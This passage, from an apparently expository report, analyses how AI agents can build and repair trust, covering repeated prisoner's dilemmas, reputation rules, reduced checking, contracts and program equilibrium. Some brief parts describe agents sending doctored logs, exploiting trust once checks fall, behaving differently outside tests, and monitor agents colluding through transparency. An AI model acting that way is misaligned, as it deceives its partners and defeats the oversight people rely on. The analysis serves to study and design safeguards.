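1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent can forgive up to one defection in three. At that rate, a single defection gains nothing on average, because the defector gains 2 points now and has a 2/3 chance of losing 3 later. With a 1% error rate, two agents that forgive at this rate cooperate in 97% of their moves.

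The safe rate of forgiveness depends heavily on the payoffs, which agents may not know. If a lone defector earned 5.5 points, an agent could safely forgive only one defection in six, and at 6 points it could forgive none. The forgiving agent also does worse against a partner that always defects, averaging 0.67 points instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting too.

Another remedy is win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov. An agent following it repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose Southnet's agent defects by mistake. It earns 5, so it defects again, while Northnet's agent earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. The agents also return to cooperation this way after one of them misreads a move.

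Win-stay lose-shift does badly against constant defectors. The agent alternates between cooperation and defection and averages half a point per round, while the defector averages 3, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, found that learning agents come to exploit the rule this way at every nonzero noise level tested. The rule also leads an agent to exploit partners that always cooperate. It gets 5 points from one accidental defection, so it keeps defecting until another accident stops it.

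Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition under which a population using win-stay lose-shift can resist other strategies. If *w* is the chance of another round, it is

*T* + *wP* < *R* + *wR*

The left side is an agent's payoff over two rounds if it defects once and then goes through the round of mutual defection that restores cooperation. The right side is its payoff if it cooperates in both rounds. With a lone defector's payoff of 5, the condition fails for any *w* below 1, but with a payoff of 3.5 it holds whenever *w* exceeds 1/4.

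Contrite strategies avoid rewarding defectors by tracking who was at fault. In contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed, each player has a good or bad standing. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives it bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. A player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

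If Southnet's agent defects by mistake, it loses its good standing. In the next round it cooperates while Northnet's agent retaliates. Cooperating restores its good standing, and Northnet's agent keeps its own because the retaliation was justified. Both cooperate from then on. A constant defector can exploit a contrite player only in the first round. In a long enough game with rare execution errors, an opponent can't do better against a contrite player than by following the same rule.

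The remedy fails if the agents disagree about who was at fault. Suppose Northnet's agent misreads a cooperative move by Southnet's agent as a defection. It defects in the next round, believing this is justified, but Southnet's agent sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Northnet's agent sees that retaliation as a second unprovoked defection. They take turns defecting, as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would, and average 2.5 points instead of 3.

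| Rule | Pair recovers from an execution error | Pair recovers from a misperception | Average against a constant defector | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | yes | yes | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | yes | yes | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | yes | no | 1 | 1 |

Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and random new ones appear. Moves went wrong 0.1% of the time, but players never misread a move. For each of two payoffs to a lone defector, they started 100 populations containing only constant defectors. With a payoff of 5.5, 79 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants. With a payoff of 3.5, 71 did, and nine got stuck with a rule under which players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These results favour contrition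 for agents that sometimes make the wrong move but read others' moves correctly, which may be the less common case in software. For agents that also misread moves, they propose a variant of win-stay lose-shift, Prudent Pavlov, which they report is stable and immune to both kinds of error.

An agent can also estimate what its partner intended instead of applying a fixed rule. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) reports that such a strategy sustains cooperation over a wider range of noise levels than earlier strategies.

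### Misperception between agents that want peace

Misread actions can do even more lasting damage when agents use them to judge what kind of partner they have. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study repeated play of the version of their security dilemma in which the second mover may misread cooperation as defection, but never the reverse. The players take turns moving first. Each is permanently normal or bad and cares only about its payoff in the current round, so nobody cooperates just to test a partner.

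Suppose a normal player earns 1 from mutual cooperation, 0.5 from defecting alone and 0 from mutual defection, and loses 3 by cooperating alone. Each player has a 10% chance of being bad, and second movers misread 5% of cooperative moves. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, a first mover cooperates if it thinks its partner is less than 21% likely to be bad.

Northnet's and Southnet's agents are both normal. Northnet's agent opens by cooperating, but Southnet's agent misreads the move and raises its estimate of the probability that Northnet's agent is bad from 10% to 69%. What happens next depends on whether Northnet's agent learns of the misreading.

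If Northnet's agent knows that its move was misread, for example from a delivery report that both agents can see, the damage is temporary. Southnet's agent opens the second round by defecting, but Northnet's agent knows why and doesn't think worse of it. When Northnet's agent next opens a round, it cooperates again, and Southnet's agent has a 95% chance of reading the move correctly. If it does, it knows that its partner is normal, because bad players never cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players always reach lasting peace in this version, even after a long run of misreadings.

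If Northnet's agent doesn't learn of the misreading, the conflict is permanent. It sees Southnet's agent defect in the second round, which has three possible explanations: its partner is bad, its partner misread the first move, or it has just misread its partner's move. It now puts the chance that its partner is bad at 53%, far above the 21% limit, so it opens the third round by defecting. Southnet's agent learns nothing from this, because a normal player and a bad one would both defect at this point. Its estimate stays at 69%, so it defects too, and neither agent does anything afterwards that could change the other's estimate.

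Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "spiral" for a long conflict that starts from one misperception, and "trap" for a permanent one. The trap comes from the misunderstanding that follows the misperception, when Northnet's agent doesn't know what Southnet's agent saw. Each agent then believes the other's defection started the conflict, as both sides do in many wars. The misperception alone doesn't cause the trap, since it also occurs in the public version, which has no trap.

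The trap depends on no agent being willing to take a short-term risk. An agent that cared about later rounds might cooperate during a conflict to see whether its partner responds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this as one way out, along with gestures that are hard to misread, such as when Nelson Mandela appeared at the 1995 Rugby World Cup in the jersey of a team associated with apartheid. Their model does not yet include either.

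### Why rarer misperceptions may not bring peace

Forgetting can also end a conflict. In a third version, each player knows only what it saw when its partner last moved first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky are thinking of successive generations of two hostile groups, but an AI agent that starts each job with only a note about the previous encounter would be in a similar position.

A note that the partner defected is strong evidence that the partner is bad early on, when few misreadings can have happened. Later it is weaker evidence, because a misreading in any earlier round could have started a conflict that is still going on. In the example, it takes 11 rounds for the chance that the partner is bad to fall below 21%. The next first mover therefore cooperates whatever its note records. If its partner is normal and reads the move correctly, peace returns until another misreading starts a new conflict.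 Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which stopped and restarted several times from 1851 on. The exact timing depends on the assumption that players can count the rounds. If they can't, the cycles are irregular.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when a game is repeated and memories are short, conflicts between players who both want peace need not become rare as perception improves. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that such conflicts are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In the repeated game, rarer misperceptions start fewer conflicts, but each lasts longer, because an apparent defection is then more convincing evidence of a bad partner. If players misread only 0.1% of cooperative moves, one apparent defection raises the estimated probability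 that the partner is bad from 10% to 99%.

The example shows the size of this effect most clearly. A round counts as conflict in the table if at least one player defects. Nineteen per cent of pairs include a bad player, so they are in conflict in every round.

| Cooperative moves misread | Rounds between fresh starts | Normal pairs' rounds in conflict | Normal pairs' share of all conflict | The same share in a one-shot game |
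|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| 1% | 43 | 19% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 408 | 18% | 43% | 0.4% |

In the repeated game, making misperception fifty times rarer reduces conflict between normal players by less than a third. In the one-shot game, where the second mover sees the first move and the players don't meet again, such conflict almost disappears, as Kydd predicted. The two views therefore differ less on perception than on what happens after a mistake.

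Reducing mistrust works much better here. If 1% of players are bad instead of 10%, and players misread 0.1% of cooperative moves, normal pairs are in conflict in only 1.6% of rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears if both mistrust and misperception approach zero, but not if only misperception does. For AI agents, more accurate logs may therefore achieve little unless owners also have reason to believe that bad agents are rare.

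### When reconciliation fails in public

An agent that remembers a defection could try to reassure its partner before they play again. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds this possibility to the version with short memories. The players move simultaneously and can mistake cooperation for defection or defection for cooperation. Before each encounter, the more experienced player may give up some of its payoff to send the newcomer a private, reassuring message.

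In the equilibrium they study, a normal sender gives up points to send the message only if it remembers a defection, and not always then. Bad players sometimes send it too, so that recipients are only just willing to cooperate. With the payoffs used above, and a sender that thinks its partner is 50% likely to be bad, no normal player gives up more than 0.5 points to send the message. If sending it takes less than about 0.21 points, recipients respond so rarely that even a normal sender defects after offering reassurance. Between those values, the sender cooperates and the message can prevent a conflict.

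Private messages make conflicts start less often but do not shorten them. In this model, a conflict between normal players ends only when somebody mistakes a defection for cooperation. With a 5% error rate, that takes 20 rounds on average.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let some messages leak. When one does, all later players see that a player offered reassurance and whether peace or conflict followed. For any positive chance of a leak, two equilibria exist over some range of costs and payoffs. In one, the first leaked success leads to permanent peace, while in the other, a leaked failure leads to permanent conflict because later recipients ignore all reassurance. Even where conflict is not permanent, a leaked failure can make it last longer than it would with private messages if recipients react harshly enough to the record.

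Which of the two equilibria the players reach depends on how they expect each other to read the record, so the model doesn't determine it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges only where the audience can coordinate on forgiveness, and private channels elsewhere.

This result is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that public misperceptions lead to peace, because different facts are public in the two models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, both players know what the second mover saw, so they can recognise an innocent mistake. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's, the record shows only that conflict followed an offer of peace. A shared log showing that Northnet's file arrived incomplete could therefore help two agents return to cooperation, while a public count of failed exchanges might make other agents refuse to try it.

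### Losing trust in everyone

Agents that meet a new partner each time cannot repair a particular relationship, but they can learn how far to trust the population. *Learning about a population of agents and the evolution of trust* (Bower, Garber and Watson, 1997) studies this kind of learning, in which bad experiences can end trust for good because an agent that stops dealing with others also stops learning about them.

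In the assurance game with a confidence threshold of 75%, suppose that 90% of possible partners would cooperate but Northnet's agent doesn't know this. It starts with 80% trust, as if it had already met ten partners and eight had cooperated, and updates this share after each encounter. If its first partner defects, its trust falls to 8/11, or 73%, which is below the threshold. It then refuses to deal with anyone, so it sees no further evidence and never corrects its mistaken belief. This happens to 10% of such agents at the first encounter, and to about another 8% later, after they happen to meet too many defectors.

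An agent that valued information for later use would take longer to give up on its partners. But too much trust would still be easier to correct than too little, because only the overly trusting agent keeps meeting partners who can prove it wrong.

If the partners are also learning, one agent's withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. In *Interpersonal trust*, Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes (2024) study a population whose members meet at random, play a coordination game with varying payoffs, and keep a running estimate of how others behave. They prove that, with probability one, the whole population eventually either always cooperates or always defects. The outcome can depend on chance, so a population can end in universal defection even if its agents were no worse at the start than those in a population that ends in cooperation.

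## Theory: how reputation and commitment can sustain trust

### Rules for judging conduct

An agent that never meets the same partner twice has no retaliation to fear, but it may still cooperate if later partners hear what it did. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. In the standard model, a donor decides whether to give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. Observers then rate the donor good or bad, and later donors help agents with good ratings and refuse those with bad ones.

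Suppose helping costs 1 point and is worth 5, and Southnet's agent has a bad rating for sending doctored logs. It asks Northnet's agent for help, and Northnet's agent refuses. Agents of other networks see the refusal and have to rate Northnet's agent. The table shows the ratings that three common rules prescribe, using the definitions in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*

| The donor's action | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
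|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | **bad** | **good** | **good** |

Under image scoring, observers ignore the reason for a refusal, so Northnet's agent gets a bad rating for punishing a known defector. It has saved 1 point but may lose 5 when it next needs help. A selfish agent would rather help the defector and keep its good rating, and then nobody punishes defectors. Researchers suspected image scoring of being unstable for this reason, as Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) note in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. If Northnet's agent punishes anyway, every donor that then refuses to help it also gets a bad rating.

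Simple standing, like Sugden's contrite tit-for-tat, treats defection against a wrongdoer as justified. Under this rule, Northnet's agent keeps its good rating whether it helps a bad recipient or refuses. Under stern judging, it must refuse, because helping a bad recipient is an offence. Every encounter then has exactly one right move, and an agent with a bad rating can recover by making that move once.

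*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated 64 groups of 64 agents, with each group using one rule. Groups that did well passed parts of their rule on to others. Stern judging emerged across 500 runs for each value of the benefit. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* similarly reports that, in the wider literature, stern judging produces the most cooperation among rules of this complexity, simple standing comes close, and image scoring generally can't raise cooperation above 50%.

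These results assume that everyone agrees on each agent's rating. In the simulations of Pacheco and colleagues, one witness rates the donor and the whole group adopts that rating, even when the witness is mistaken. The theory for this public case is well developed. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) completely characterises the stable rules, including when agents make errors.

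### When observers disagree

Stern judging fails when each agent keeps its own ratings and sometimes misreads an action. Suppose Northnet's agent wrongly thinks that Eastnet's agent is bad and refuses to help it. Everyone else thinks Eastnet's agent is good, so they give Northnet's agent a bad rating for refusing.

Under stern judging, if nobody misreads the action, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Two observers who disagree about a recipient therefore also disagree about any donor that deals with it, and new errors keep adding disagreements. If all agents judge this way, see every interaction and misread a share *ε* of actions, the probability that two observers agree after a chain of *n* judgements is

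1/2 + (1 − 2*ε*)²ⁿ / 2

With a 5% error rate, they agree 67% of the time after five judgements and 56% after ten. Agreement decays in the same way as between two tit-for-tat players, and rarer errors again only slow the decay.

Hilbe and colleagues found this outcome in simulations where each bystander saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. Under stern judging, ratings became random, so constant defectors had good ratings half the time. The researchers then let agents copy successful strategies, choosing among one judging rule, constant cooperation and constant defection. When the rule was stern judging, constant defectors made up almost the whole population in the long run. When it was simple standing, they did so 99.4% of the time. Defectors can get good ratings under simple standing by refusing to help each other, so they are hard to displace once they are common.

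Of the eight rules that work best with public ratings, only one, consistent standing, did well against both alternatives. It resembles stern judging but requires two agents with bad ratings to help each other. Agents used it 89% of the time, yet the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. A group using it always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate.

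One remedy is to let a public body publish ratings. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reports that a body of suitable size and strictness can raise cooperation to at least the level reached under stern judging, whichever rule the society uses. This assumes that everyone accepts the published ratings. Gossip might help too. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail when information is private may sustain full cooperation if agents share and discuss what they saw.

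Other remedies change the ratings themselves. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces good-or-bad ratings with a graded score, so that one misread action need not ruin a reputation. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes that observers leave a donor's rating unchanged whenever the recipient is rated bad. Northnet's agent would then keep its current rating if it refused Southnet's. In the simulations with private errors, however, agents used this rule only 24% of the time and constant defection 70% of the time.

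### What a few past actions can support

Agents can also look directly at a few of a partner's past actions instead of using ratings. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each encounter, an agent sees a small random sample of what its partner did to others. A few agents follow fixed habits even when these earn them less, and their presence is enough to stop most of the mechanisms that earlier papers had proposed for such populations from working.

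If greed (the gain from defecting against a cooperator) is larger than fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector), always defecting is the only stable outcome, however many past actions agents see. If fear is larger, full cooperation is possible as long as agents see at least two past actions.

A visible defection damages an agent's record equally, whoever the partner was. An agent that defects only sometimes should therefore do so where the immediate gain is greatest. If the gain from defecting against a cooperator (greed) exceeds the gain from defecting against a defector (fear), the best targets are partners with clean records, because they are likely to cooperate. Agents would then treat partners with bad records better than those with good ones, and constant defectors would do best. If fear exceeds greed, defecting gains most against likely defectors, so agents have a reason to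 punish partners with bad records and spare those with good ones.

In the cooperative outcome, agents cooperate if a sample of their partner's past actions shows no defection, defect if it shows two or more, and defect with some probability *q* if it shows exactly one. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −2. Defecting then gains an agent 1 point against a cooperator (greed) and 2 against a defector (fear). If agents see two past actions, each defection appears in two later samples on average. Each time, the partner defects in response with probability *q*, and the agent gets −2 instead of 1, so the total expected loss is 6*q*. This loss must be at least 1 to deter defection against a cooperator. If it exceeded 2, agents would be too worried about their own records to punish even a certain defector. So *q* must lie between 1/6 and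 1/3.

The condition on greed and fear rules out cooperation in some standard games. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so full cooperation cannot last. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, greed and fear are equal, a borderline case the theorem does not cover. They are also equal when two agents each decide whether to help the other at a loss to itself. The claim that defection is the only stable outcome assumes that agents respond only to the sample. For agents that can use more of their own experience, Heller and Mohlin rule out only full cooperation.

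The sample's content can matter more than its size. Suppose agents can see whether an earlier encounter ended in conflict but not who caused it. Each defection then counts against the victim as well as the defector. Cooperation survives only if greed is less than half of what a cooperator loses when its partner defects. Otherwise, deterring defection takes a response so strong that each defection leads to at least one more on average.

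Cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if agents see only how a partner treated cooperators. Punishing a defector then does not appear on the punisher's record, which solves the problem that Northnet's agent faced under image scoring. A registry of network agents could apply this by listing refusals to share logs with honest partners but not refusals to share with known cheats, provided it can tell honest partners from cheats.

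### Trust as checking less often

These models assume that agents can observe conduct without effort, but checking whether a log is complete takes time and computing. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) adds this burden to the repeated prisoner's dilemma by reducing a player's payoff each time it checks its partner's move. A tit-for-tat player has to check every round because it copies its partner's last move. A trusting player starts the same way, but after enough rounds of cooperation it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as this reduction in checking, which an observer can measure without knowing what the agent believes.

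Subtracting 1 from prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 makes mutual defection worth zero. In a 50-round game with these adjusted payoffs, each check on the other player deducts 0.25 points. A tit-for-tat player checks every round, while a trusting player checks only a quarter of the time after three rounds of cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players score 37.5 points each, and two trusting players score 46.3 each on average.

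A partner can exploit trust by cooperating until it is trusted and then always defecting. Against the trusting player above, it defects for four rounds on average before discovery and earns about 10 points, far less than it would by staying honest. But if the trusting player checks only 2% of the time, the exploiter has about 31 rounds before discovery and earns 64 points, compared with 49 for an honest partner. Exploitation earns more than honesty once checks fall below about 3.5% of rounds. Cutting checks from 25% to 2% saves the trusting player less than 3 points, so it gains little in this example by giving up almost all its checks.

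Perret and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which agents copy successful strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting players were the most common type when checking costs were intermediate, even with exploiters present. Making trusting strategies available also raised cooperation. Reducing trusting players' checks from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in Chicken and the assurance game. Han and colleagues found that trust does best in long interactions of intermediate importance. When little is at stake, even a few checks may not be worthwhile, and when a lot is at stake, checking every time can be.

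In the assurance game, trusting players were common but did not increase cooperation as long as nobody made mistakes. Tit-for-tat players help start cooperation there, but after that, agents that always cooperate do just as well without losing any payoff to checking. When agents sometimes made the wrong move by accident, the trusting strategy increased cooperation in all three games. A trusting player overlooks any slip that happens in a round it doesn't check, whereas a tit-for-tat player retaliates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy's effect was largest when 2% to 3% of moves went wrong.

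The model may make trust harder to restore than it is in practice, because a trusting player that catches one defection never trusts again. It also fixes in advance how many good rounds a player requires before trusting and how often it checks afterward. Agents that could adjust these settings might require a longer trial period as exploiters became more common.

Checks can also support outside penalties. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to keep using and checking an AI system, and developers who decide whether to build a safe one. In the model, safe systems become widely used only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of a safe one and it is practical for users to check at least occasionally. Otherwise, users either adopt unsafe systems or adopt none.

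### A contract for one encounter

Reputation and checking both rely on later rounds, whereas a contract like the earlier two-point penalty can make cooperation the best choice in a single encounter. To find the smallest penalty that works, suppose an agent that defects alone must give its partner *x* points. The table shows what an agent earns in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

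| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | *x* |
| Agent defects | 3 − *x* | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 is more than 3 − *x*. If the partner defects, it is better when *x* is more than 1. Both conditions require *x* to be above 1. With a payment of 1.1 points, for example, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1.9 if the partner cooperates, and 1.1 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In general, the payment has to exceed both greed and fear.

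Neither agent then needs to know what the other wants. Even a partner with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "bad", will cooperate if the payment exceeds its greed and fear. Owners unsure of the payoffs can set a higher payment, which costs them nothing as long as both agents cooperate and nobody wrongly accuses them.

Such mistakes raise the payment needed. Suppose that each agent found to have defected pays *x* to the other, so that the payments cancel out if both have. If the judge detects a share *d* of real defections and wrongly reports a share *f* of cooperative moves as defections, cooperation is the best choice only if

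*x* > 1 / (*d* − *f*)

With 80% detection and 10% false reports, the payment has to exceed 1.43 points. If false reports are as common as correct ones, no payment is large enough.

### Commitments that depend on the partner's commitment

An agent would not want to sign such a contract if its partner remained free to defect without paying. A conditional commitment removes this risk by binding an agent only if its partner is bound too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) shows that such promises need careful wording. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's move, the promises allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one player promises to match the other's move and the other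 promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves keeps both promises.

Commitments can sustain cooperation when each one responds to the other player's commitment instead of that player's final move. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer always fights. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and fights otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, whatever the other side does, and if both hire one, both cooperate. With a sufficiently rich set of commitments, players in any two-player game can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone, and every player stays free not to commit.

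Suppose that each agent can delegate its move to a mediator, which acts like one flexible lawyer for both sides. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that delegates earns 2 if its partner does too, and can't be exploited if its partner doesn't. As with the lawyers, delegating is never worse than playing alone. Unlike the contract, a mediator requires no payments, but both agents have to give up control of their moves.

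Agents can cooperate without a mediator if they can read each other's programs. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can compare its own text with the other program's before choosing a move. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Each player then earns 2. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to change its program.

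This equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one program is enough to turn cooperation into defection. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates at once with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how its partner would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other until one cooperates at once, and every level above copies that move. If the probability is 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. A partner that always defects gains almost nothing, because the program cooperates with it only 5% of the time. The method becomes impractical with more players. With three, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

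A program can also search for a proof that its partner will cooperate, and defect unless it finds one. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they search long enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a statement is provable if its truth provably follows from its own provability. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because if a proof of it existed, both would find the proof and cooperate, so such a proof does exist.

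Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer and settled what happens when the cautious program meets a trusting one that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, and any proof into an equally long proof of the opposite move. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates. Cooperating unless there is proof of bad intentions is therefore exploitable, even between programs that can read each other perfectly.

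### What commitments require

A commitment works only if others can verify it, something enforces it, and it fully describes the relevant actions.

| Arrangement | Others must verify | Enforced by | The parties must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with payments | who defected | an authority that can collect payment | which actions count as defection |
| Mediator | who delegated, and the mediator's rule | the mediator, which makes the moves | each move the mediator should make |
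| Program equilibrium | which programs will run | the computer that runs them | the possible moves, in an agreed language |

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists the usual ways these conditions fail. Legal contracts are expensive to enforce and leave gaps. If Northnet's contract requires "complete logs", for example, Southnet's agent might send them in a format that takes days to decode. Mediators may have interests of their own. Others may not be able to inspect a program fully, or its owner may change it after the inspection. Tennenholtz also has to assume that every program stops and produces a move.

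Partial inspection can be useless. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can switch to any move without changing what its partner sees, reading programs adds no stable outcomes to those of the original game, so mutual defection remains the only one in the prisoner's dilemma. Passing a set of tests therefore gives no assurance about an agent that can recognise real encounters and behave differently in them. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with intermediate amounts of information, in which greater transparency increased cooperation in both the stable outcomes and the outcomes that evolved. They see this partly as a danger, because AI agents assigned to check each other might use the same transparency to collude.

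Secure hardware can help with verification. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running and prevent the machine's owner from altering that code. Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that running language models this way on recent Nvidia chips reduces performance by less than 7%, though researchers have demonstrated attacks that leak information from such hardware. Knowing which model is running doesn't show what it will do, because nobody can work out its behaviour by inspecting its internal numbers. However, Tennenholtz's rule only requires comparing texts, so a short, verifiable program that controls the agent's final move could apply it without anyone understanding the model.

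### Matching the remedy to the cause

The contract worked by charging the defector and compensating the victim. Separating these two payments shows which motive each one removes. The table uses the same prisoner's dilemma, with a payment of 1.5 points whenever exactly one agent defects.

| Arrangement | Greed | Fear | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defector pays a court | −0.5 | 1 | Assurance game |
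| Insurer pays the victim | 1 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| Defector pays the victim | −0.5 | −0.5 | Cooperating is always best |

A fine paid to a court removes the temptation to defect but doesn't compensate the victim, so an agent still needs to be two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Insurance against a partner's defection removes the fear of being exploited, but agents are still tempted to defect.

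When agents would defect only out of fear that their partner will, a guarantee can sustain cooperation with little or no compensation. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, promising a lone cooperator slightly more than 3 points makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. If both agents have these payoffs and make no errors, both cooperate and the guarantor never has to compensate anyone. Reliable information about a partner's record can also be enough to sustain cooperation, as can messages that don't themselves affect payoffs, under the conditions described earlier.

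When an agent is tempted to defect, sustaining trust requires that defection have a consequence for it. A contract can penalize the agent immediately, while damage to its reputation hurts it only later, and not at all if its owner replaces it with a new agent. A contract that charges the owner solves this problem.

Misreading needs a different remedy, because larger penalties don't correct the record and may fall on honest agents. Shared ratings keep private errors from multiplying, and forgiveness or less frequent checking keeps a single error from starting a conflict. Programs that read each other's code before acting don't need to observe past moves, but they can still fail if a move is carried out wrongly. If fear, temptation and misreading occur together, misreading has to be addressed first, because until the agents or their judge can tell cooperation from defection fairly reliably,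 bad ratings and contractual payments give them little reason to cooperate.

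## Experiments with people

Economists have measured doubt and defection in people far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI agents. They have mostly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical experiment, students play against anonymous partners on computers and earn money for their points. After each round, a random draw decides whether the pair plays another, so nobody knows which round will be the last. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start again.

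### How sure of a partner people need to be

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, measure how risky cooperation is by reducing the repeated game to a choice between two strategies. One is to defect in every round. The other, called Grim, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.8 chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average, and a player's average total is:

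| | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Grim | 15 | 4 |
| Player always defects | 9 | 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Grim earns 6 points more than constant defection if the partner also plays Grim, and 1 point less if the partner always defects. The confidence threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.14. It applies here to the probability that the partner plays Grim, not just to the partner's next move. If *w* is the chance of another round and *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the four payoffs from highest to lowest, then

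confidence threshold = (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *w*) − (*T* − *P*)]

When the chance of another round falls to 0.6, games last 2.5 rounds on average. Grim then gains 1 point against a Grim player and loses 1 against a constant defector, so the threshold rises to 0.5. The threshold reaches 1 when the chance of another round is 0.5. Below that chance, constant defection is better even against Grim.

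To see whether people respond to this threshold, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers covering 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and game length. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Confidence threshold | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| 1/2 or lower | 54% | 56% | 63% |

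A threshold below 1/2 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two experiments with a 7/8 chance of another round had different thresholds. In one, the threshold was about 5%, and 86% of players opened the seventh game by cooperating. In the other, the threshold was 35% because a lone cooperator lost much more, and only about a third of players opened that game by cooperating. By the fifteenth game, each drop of 10 percentage points in the threshold below 1/2 raised cooperation by about 11 points, while differences above 1/2 had no clear effect.

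The measure considers only two strategies, a simplification that fits the data fairly well. Constant defection, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for most players in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers have estimated strategies. Win-stay lose-shift, which does well in simulations, is rare among people. Dal Bó and Fréchette caution that one cannot tell from the data whether their measure predicts better than a simpler index, because the two track each other so closely in these experiments. That index is the gap between the actual chance of another round and the chance at which the threshold equals 1/2.

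Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though the new partner was usually someone else. People seem to learn how far to trust the population, as in the model by Bower and colleagues. A few bad encounters could therefore push a group near the threshold towards lasting defection.

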